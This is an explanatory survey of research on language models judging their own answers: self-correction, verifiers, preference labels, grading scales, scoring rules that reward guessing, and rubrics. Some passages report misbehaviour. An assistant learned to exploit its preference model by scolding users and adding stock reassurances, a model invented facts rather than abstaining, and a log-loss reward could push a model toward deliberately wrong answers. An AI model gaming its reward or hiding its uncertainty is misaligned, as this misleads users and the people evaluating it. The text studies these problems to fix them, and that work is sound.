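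Calibration improved when the prompt included twenty examples with known verdicts. Showing the model several of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs. With this help, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers in general. The twenty examples need an answer key, so the model wasn't judging entirely unaided.

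Calibration and accuracy also fell when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test, and the model chose that option too rarely. Models trained as chatbots with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the log-odds of their answers by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This correction lowers a probability of 99% to about 86%.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. After training on trivia, the largest model was given pairs of trivia questions, one it could answer and one it couldn't, and scored the answerable one higher in 86% of them, where guessing would give 50%. On a story-completion task, the figure was 61%. It rose to 85% when the training included that task, so self-knowledge learned on one kind of question carried over only partly to another.

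### Taking away the answer key

A system that retries needs a way to decide whether to keep an answer or change it. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that several reported successes, including Reflexion's on HotPotQA, had used the true answers to make that decision. They repeated the experiments with and without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. When the key was used, the loop stopped as soon as an answer was right; otherwise, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

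| Model and method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, with the key | 84.3% | 89.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-3.5, without the key | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4, with the key | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4, without the key | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

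When an answer key decides which answers the model retries, accuracy can't fall, because the model never gets to change a right answer. On CommonSenseQA, telling the model its answer is wrong also rules out one of the five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options in both rounds, it would have reached about 88%, so its 89.7% is little evidence of self-correction. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing but scored only 85.5%.

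Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the mathematics problems. When it did change an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA, probably because the wrong options are loosely related to the question and the request for a review implied that something was wrong.

A fair test also has to account for the extra computation. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, an older GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine. Three copies of the model that debated and produced nine answers between them scored 83.0%. Dou and colleagues used true verdicts only during training. When no verdict was available, their reflection model revised every answer, right or wrong, and they chose the final answer by a vote over the original and revised answers.

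Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a poor first prompt. In an earlier study, self-correction had raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44% to 67%, but the request for feedback explained the task better than the original instructions did. With clearer instructions from the start, the model scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered its score to 75.1%.

### GPT-4 against a sound verifier

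In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on tasks where a program can check every answer exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, each point in a network must get a colour so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with its terms disguised. GPT-4 tried 100 problems of each kind, with up to 15 attempts per problem.

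| Source of the verdicts | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer only) | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program, pass or fail only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program, naming the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program, with 15 fresh attempts and no feedback | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

In separate checks, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded nearly every correct answer. On ordinary Blocksworld, it rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, and using its own verdicts improved the score.

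False fails explain only part of the collapse on graph colouring. GPT-4's later attempts must also have been worse than its first. If every attempt had kept the original 16% chance of being right, GPT-4's error rates would have left the final score at about 13%, but it was 2%. Each new prompt contained all of GPT-4's earlier criticism, which often mentioned links that didn't exist.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier. The results on three of the tasks fit this conclusion. On Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, a difference too large to be due to chance.

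Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that self-checking got its good reputation partly from tasks for which nobody can write a sound verifier. On those tasks, people can easily mistake a model for a competent critic.

### When a retry helps

Suppose a model answers once, judges its answer, and tries once more if the verdict is a fail. Let p be the accuracy of first answers and r the accuracy of retries. Let f be the false-fail rate, here the share of right answers that get a fail, and g the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that get a pass. Then

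final accuracy = p(1 − f) + [pf + (1 − p)(1 − g)]r

The first term counts right answers that pass. The bracket counts all answers that fail, right or wrong. These are retried, and a share r of the retries succeeds.

Suppose a model's first answers are correct with probability p = 0.7, and its retries with probability r = 0.6. If it rejects 10% of its correct answers and accepts 10% of its wrong ones, final accuracy is 0.63 + 0.34 × 0.6, or about 0.83. If both error rates are 40%, final accuracy is 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.6, or about 0.70, so the extra work brings no improvement over the first answers.

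In general, the loop helps only if

(1 − p)(1 − g)r > pf(1 − r)

The left side is the share of answers that the retry fixes, and the right side is the share that it spoils. A more accurate model has fewer mistakes for the retry to fix and more correct answers for it to spoil. With both error rates at 0.1 and r at 0.6, a model that starts at 95% accuracy ends at about 94%.

The formula assumes that a retry is equally likely to succeed whether the first answer was right or wrong, which is unlikely in practice. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, avoids the assumption by measuring the two cases separately:

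change in accuracy = (1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. On 1,319 GSM8K problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus first got 1,220 right. Its revisions fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of the right ones. The recovery rate was 27% and the harm rate only 2.5%, yet the model ended up four answers worse off. (About half of its first attempts hit a limit on reasoning length, so it might do better with more room.)

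### Newer models checking themselves

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks without giving them any outside feedback. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about inferring causes from correlations. Some gains were large. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. This model normally scores far above 17.4% on GSM8K, so much of the gain may come from a poor first prompt, as in the writing task above.

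Choosing which answers to revise can work better than revising them all. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer. It reached 86.0% when a small classifier, trained on known outcomes, chose which answers to revise from signals such as the model's confidence. On other tasks, such classifiers blocked useful revisions. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

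The most favourable recent evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), in which five models answered questions and then revised their answers without feedback. One task was SAT, which asks for true/false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. These values can be very hard to find but are simple to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On the open-ended questions of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 80.9% to 82.3%.

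So the 2023 paper's title no longer holds as a general rule. The gains are less convincing where answers are hard to check. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. That looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with a majority vote, so some of the gains may come from extra computation rather than self-criticism.

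*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that asking a reasoning model for a further check may add little because the model has often checked its work already. The researchers searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". They found self-checking in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

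Their study covered 37 models and nine tasks, and used a measure called verifier gain:

gain = share of passed answers that are right − accuracy of the solver

This is the most a system could gain by drawing new answers until one passes. In the example with p = 0.7 and both error rates at 0.4, 42 of every 54 answers that pass are right. That is 78%, a gain of 8 points. The same verdicts didn't help with a single retry because the retry was less accurate than the first answer and nobody checked it.

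Models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from verifying those of other model families. In both Qwen families, reasoning training made models accept more of their own wrong answers, though it made them better at judging other families' answers. Verifiers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. Verification helped most with Sudoku, logic and mathematics, and less with factual questions, since checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

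### Handing the check to a stronger model

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answer each mathematics problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a checker, the only part of the setup that varied, examined one solution for each distinct answer and could overrule the majority.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
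|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks its own answers | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks them, same prompt | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b judges in free prose | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Best possible choice among the four | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

A checker's pass should overrule a vote only if it is strong evidence that the answer is right. On GSM8K, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. The odds differ by a factor of about 32, so to justify choosing the lone answer, a checker must be more than 32 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one. This ratio was 1.6 for the small models judging themselves and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b.

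The small models often looked at the right evidence but misread it. In one problem, a girl earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The model quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that paid her for every mowing.

The checker was roughly 10 to 30 times the size of the solvers and came from a different family, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its strength from the effect of its independence. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b does when it solves the problems itself. If it would have scored higher that way, there would be little reason to use the small models' answers.

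### Training a model to say yes or no

Developers can also train a verifier instead of borrowing a stronger model. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on right and wrong solutions followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" A solution's score is the probability of "Yes", much like P(True), except that the model has been trained to give this verdict. When a system generates several solutions, it keeps the one with the highest score.

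This simple version did about as well as a conventional classifier, which outputs a score directly. A version that first wrote out a step-by-step check did better. Because a single check can contain mistakes, the researchers sampled 32 checks and averaged the probability of "Yes" across them.

One problem involved two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution left out the word "each" and gave $8 as the price of the pair. The classifier scored it 0.999, and the verifier that reasoned first scored it 0.0015.

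This verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. On much harder competition problems, it raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, although it had trained only on school mathematics. The verifier was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, yet it chose better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, which judged its own solutions without special training.

Gemini had also written the checks used for training, but it was given a correct solution to refer to, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. The training data therefore contained information that Gemini didn't have when it judged alone.

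Adding correct solutions to the training data made the verifiers better at judging, though adding too many made them worse. However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones without learning to produce the right ones.

### A-or-B choices as training labels

A model's judgements can also be used to train another model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used them in place of human labels for harm when training an assistant to be harmless. The assistant wrote two responses to each harmful request. A feedback model then received the conversation, the two responses labelled (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the response that a wise and ethical person would more likely give.

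The researchers used the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" as labels to train a preference model, which scores single responses. The preference model learned from 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to earn high scores.

Keeping the probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. A preference model typically learns scores s such that σ(s_A − s_B) matches the label, where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. A label of 0.6 requires a gap of about 0.4 between the scores, while a label of 0.99 requires 4.6. Recording only the winner would treat every narrow preference as a certainty and make the scores far too extreme.

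When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it usually stated which response was better, and this pushed the probability it gave each response close to 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities used as labels to between 40% and 60%, which made the assistant's responses less extreme. This limit preserves which response the model preferred but discards most of the information about how strongly it preferred it.

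Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. With too much training, however, it learned to exploit the preference model by scolding users or adding stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) later extended the use of a verifier's confidence to tasks with right answers. A model checks whether each response matches a reference answer, and its confidence in the match becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. The reference answer can supply knowledge that the model is missing and, as Tayal and colleagues note, can't find by criticising itself.

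## What does a pass or fail verdict leave out?

Even a correct verdict discards information. A pass doesn't show how good the work was, whether another competent judge would have failed it, or how likely the answer seemed to be right.

### Barely adequate and excellent

A pass or fail verdict leaves out how good or bad an answer is. A clear summary and one that only just covers the main points both pass, and a program that fails one test gets the same verdict as one that fails them all. In a loop like Reflexion, an answer that passes becomes the final one even if it is barely adequate. If a failed attempt gets only a "fail", the model can't tell whether its latest revision brought it closer to passing.

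Pass rates also distort comparisons between models. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve whose average is one standard deviation above the pass mark, so 84% pass. If every answer improves by one standard deviation, the pass rate rises by 14 points to 98%. A second improvement of the same size raises it by only 2 points, so someone watching the pass rate would think progress had nearly stopped.

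Statisticians have worked out what it costs to replace a score with a two-valued label. Let X be a quality score that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Y be some other measure, such as user satisfaction, that has a correlation of r with X. Let V be +1 for answers above the median and −1 for those below. Then

correlation of V and Y = r × average of |X| = r × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80r

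*Dichot Not*, a text on splitting variables in two, derives the same result from the variances. After the split, every answer in the upper half counts as 0.80 and every answer in the lower half as −0.80, which leaves 2/π, or about 64%, of the original variance. A correlation of 0.50 with user satisfaction would fall to 0.40. The number of items needed to detect a weak relationship grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so an evaluator needs about 1.57 times as many verdicts as graded scores.

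Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, compared the statistical power lost by splitting a measure in two at its mean to throwing away 38% of the cases, or 60% if both measures are split. Cohen also warned that the loss grows as the cut moves away from the mean. Pass/fail cuts are often away from the mean, since most of a good model's answers pass. The table extends the calculation to uneven splits and to scales with more grades.

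| Grades | Correlation kept | Items needed, relative to exact scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 50% pass | 80% | 1.6 |
| Pass or fail, 90% pass | 58% | 2.9 |
| Pass or fail, 95% pass | 47% | 4.5 |
| Three equally common grades | 89% | 1.3 |
| Five equally common grades | 94% | 1.1 |

Three grades recover about half of what an even pass/fail split loses, and five recover most of it. These figures assume that graders can apply the extra grades accurately, which has to be tested.

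### Do more grades help in practice?

Human ratings usually become more reliable and valid as a scale gains points, up to a limit. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman had 149 people rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven points. A research review, *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (2025), cites a simulation in which scales with four to seven points performed best.

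However, MeasuringU's *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough?* describes a 1971 experiment by Matell and Jacoby, in which 360 students answered a 60-item questionnaire with between 2 and 19 points per item. The number of points made little difference, and the researchers concluded that two might be enough. The results are compatible if the coarseness of each answer averages out over 60 items, which can't happen with a single verdict on one essay.

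For language models, some of the early evidence came from search engines, where a model judges whether a document is relevant to a query. Many documents are partly relevant, and *Beyond Yes and No* (2023) reports that models struggled to sort these into two classes. It proposed adding labels such as "somewhat relevant", or using a numerical scale. *Likert or Not* (2025) used four models to compare sorting a whole list of documents with scoring each document separately. Sorting the list had seemed better, but much of its advantage disappeared once the scoring scale had enough levels. For many combinations of model and dataset, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

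Adding levels to a grading scale helps only up to a point. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) had models grade replies in conversations for qualities such as coherence. Five-point scales were modestly more reliable than three-point ones, but seven-point scales didn't consistently improve reliability further and sometimes reduced it.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of models with people. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each scored all 150 items from six benchmarks three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the average human and model scores using an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when the two sets of scores are identical and falls if they rank the items differently or if one group consistently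 gives higher scores.

| What the raters judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Answers to open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

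Agreement with people was highest on the 0–5 scale, both overall and on four of the six tasks. But agreement varied far more by task and by judge than by scale. On the 0–5 scale, it ranged from 0.596 for a small Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Each task had only 25 items, so some of the differences between scales could be chance.

Despite the low intraclass correlation for open-ended questions, the average gap between people's and models' scores was only 8.5% of the 0–5 scale, smaller than the 10.2% for sentence similarity. An intraclass correlation is low when the items differ little in quality, so the models may have given roughly the right scores while failing to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

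Li and colleagues didn't test a two-point scale, so their results don't show whether a pass or fail verdict would have done better or worse. They also allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater who could write 3.7 out of 5 had about as many grades available as one who could write 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tested how the range of numbers affects raters, not how many grades they need.

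### The case for pass or fail

hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), written for engineers who test AI products, argues that extra grades often cause more trouble than they are worth. Raters differ over what separates a 3 from a 4, and they retreat to the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. A pass mark forces them to decide what counts as good enough. It is also quicker, because nobody spends time debating a 3 against a 4. To track gradual progress, the article recommends several separate yes/no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer.

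Numerical scores from models shift for irrelevant reasons. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three tasks and varied only the design of the scale. Changing its format, its range or whether it included negative numbers moved scores by an average of about 0.10, after conversion to a 0-to-1 scale, and put roughly 20% of the texts in a different category. Toxicity scores moved most, perhaps because toxicity runs from none to a lot and a negative score has no obvious meaning. Giving the models detailed scoring instructions didn't make the scores more stable. Anyone who sets a pass mark on such a score will see some verdicts change with the scale. Yes/no answers are also sensitive to wording, as the moral dilemmas showed.

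Results from *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, seem to favour two grades over three. Judge models and people graded reports against specific criteria, either as pass or fail or with a third grade for partial success. Agreement between the models and people was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart.

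The agreement figures don't establish that the middle grade is useless. Merging two grades can never reduce the share of items on which two raters agree, and a scale with a single grade would produce perfect agreement. The measure used here, macro F1, averages how well the judge reproduces each grade. A random grader would score about 0.5 with two equally common grades and 0.33 with three, so some of the drop comes from having an extra grade. Establishing that the middle grade is useless would require evidence that it doesn't help predict something else, such as which report an expert prefers.

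According to the article on hamel.dev, graded scales also need larger samples to detect a difference. The calculation above gives the opposite result unless the extra grades add a lot of noise. The extra grades may add less noise than it seems, because wavering between 3 and 4 moves the score by a quarter of a five-point scale, while wavering between pass and fail moves it by the whole scale. If two raters' underlying impressions have a correlation of 0.8 and each rater passes the half of the work they rate higher, they will still give opposite verdicts on about a fifth of the items, mostly those close to the pass mark.

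Pass or fail is still the better choice when the decision has two outcomes, such as whether to release a reply to a customer, and the team can say precisely what separates a pass from a fail. The argument for it is weaker when the team wants to compare two good systems or improve one that already passes most of the time.

### When both verdicts are reasonable

If six of ten reviewers pass a piece of work and four fail it, the majority verdict is "pass", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. Recording the 60% pass rate preserves the split, but doesn't show why the reviewers differed or whether any of them thought either verdict was defensible.

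In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study indeterminate ratings, where the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer, for example because "toxic" is vaguely defined or a comment lacks context. They contrast a forced choice, in which the rater picks one answer, with a response set, in which the rater ticks every answer that could reasonably apply.

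Suppose that 65% of raters say a comment is toxic when they have to choose. That figure is compatible with quite different opinions:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Group 2 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

If the undecided raters in Group 2 split evenly, 65% of the answers in both groups will be "toxic". But 80% of raters in Group 2 accept "toxic" as a reasonable description. A children's website might want to remove any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic, while an archive might want to keep any comment that is arguably harmless. Neither can tell from the forced answers which comments meet its standard. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work back from forced choices to response sets unless raters have instructions for what to do when several answers seem right.

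Developers usually choose the judge model whose verdicts best match people's forced choices. But a person and a model may find the same two answers reasonable and choose differently between them, so they appear to disagree. They may also give the same forced answer while disagreeing about which other answers would have been acceptable. Both cases affect which model a developer picks.

The researchers tested judge models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the fluency of summaries. They asked each model for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. They then checked how well the model that scored best on each measure of agreement would filter content and estimate how common a property is.

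The models differed widely in how they broke ties. When a model chose the negative answer on the fluency of summaries, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model. In the final version of the study, with nine models, choosing a judge by its forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than choosing it by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, forced choices on toxicity ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last. Judged against response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude's filtering decisions matched people's 30% less well.

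These figures depend partly on an assumption. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated response sets by assuming a fixed chance that a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this chance over the range they had seen in the models. When it was below about 0.2 to 0.3, one of the measures based on forced choices, which compares the full spread of answers, did nearly as well as response sets. The study therefore shows that forced choices can lead to a bad choice of judge, but not how often they do.

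The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. This is like the neutral option in preference studies, except that the instructions define exactly when to use it. A team that has already collected forced choices can also collect response sets for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct most of the error.

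### A guess costs nothing

A test that marks each answer right or wrong also doesn't record how confident the test-taker was, and it rewards a model for hiding its uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

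Guessing makes sense under right-or-wrong scoring. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues conclude that declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30. The second guesses and gets 3 of them right, so it scores 73% against the first model's 70%, despite giving 27 false answers. Developers who pick models by such scores will tend to pick the one that guesses.

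The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose the evaluator wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering is worthwhile if

p − (1 − p)c > 0, which means p / (1 − p) > c

At the threshold, p equals t, so the penalty must be

c = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but 2 is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.) With a penalty of 1, the cautious model in the example keeps its 70 points and the guesser drops to 73 − 27 = 46. In a multiple-choice test with k options, a threshold of 1/k gives a penalty of 1/(k − 1), so a blind guess scores zero on average. Several school examinations, including earlier versions of the American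 SAT, have used such penalties.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain, and its score depends on whether the penalty happens to suit how often it guesses. They also want the penalties added to the main benchmarks, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if all the prominent ones reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may earn less than a fair answer containing invented facts, so a finer scale doesn't reward honesty unless the guide is written to do so.

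The paper uses the scoring rule to explain why models keep inventing facts after developers have tried to stop them. Its separate explanation for why they start is that some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained to imitate that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The paper's account of scoring is an argument about incentives, without an experiment showing that a model trained under different scoring invents fewer facts. It also leaves open whether existing models would follow a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, since they treat a slightly wrong date and a dangerous medical error alike.

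### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can create the same incentive more directly. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and changed the reward to

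R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to assess forecasts since 1950. A right answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at the same confidence but only −0.01 at a confidence of 0.1.

One might worry that the model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong, with zero confidence, so as to avoid the penalty. A little algebra shows why it shouldn't. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

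p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is highest for the answer most likely to be correct. In theory, then, the model can report its confidence honestly without becoming less accurate.

Another common penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, can reward deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The model therefore does better by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no limit.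 It presents the reward with the Brier penalty as a drop-in replacement for the right-or-wrong reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that came with paragraphs from Wikipedia. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so an error of 0 is perfect.

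| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model trained to supply the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

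On HotpotQA, the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the six other tests, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than it had been before training, which supports the concern about incentives. When the researchers trained on mathematics problems instead, adding the Brier term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it.

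A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 73% of the time and always states a confidence of 73% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. On the mathematics problems, the second model would rate a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained with the Brier term. A short round of training on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty closed this gap but lowered accuracy on unrelated tests from 50.9% to 43.8%.

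The new reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

A stated confidence is also useful after training. When the model answered a question several times, weighting each answer by its confidence worked better than a majority vote. Users can also set their own thresholds, so a hospital could ignore answers below 90% while a quiz player accepts anything above 50%. But the reward still treats every answer as entirely right or wrong, so the confidence doesn't measure how good a partly right answer is.

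The thresholds would be unreliable on unfamiliar questions. A calibration error of 0.21 means stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

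## Can a list of yes/no questions capture quality?

A judge model can give credit for a partly right answer if it answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. A rubric lists these questions, called criteria, and gives each a weight. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

### Adding up the answers

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan. Here is an invented rubric with five criteria, and the marks for two responses:

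| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | Yes | No |
| Says to cover the burn loosely | +1 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends putting ice on the burn | −4 | Yes | No |

A common formula is

score = sum of the weights marked "yes" / sum of the positive weights

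with negative results counted as zero. Response A scores (10 − 4)/10 and response B scores 6/10, so both get 60%. A gives complete advice with one harmful instruction, while B is safe but doesn't say when to see a doctor. Anyone who reads the separate marks can see the difference, which is an advantage over a single rating. A training program that uses only the total can't.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which also gives points for each fault a response avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. A and B would both score 10/14, or 71%, and a blank page would score 4/14, or 29%. A rubric percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows the formula.

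### Agreement between judges, and with people

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) replaced numerical ratings of summaries and chat replies with checklists. People chose what to check and wrote the initial questions, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added questions and filtered out unsuitable ones. A text's score was the share of questions answered "yes".

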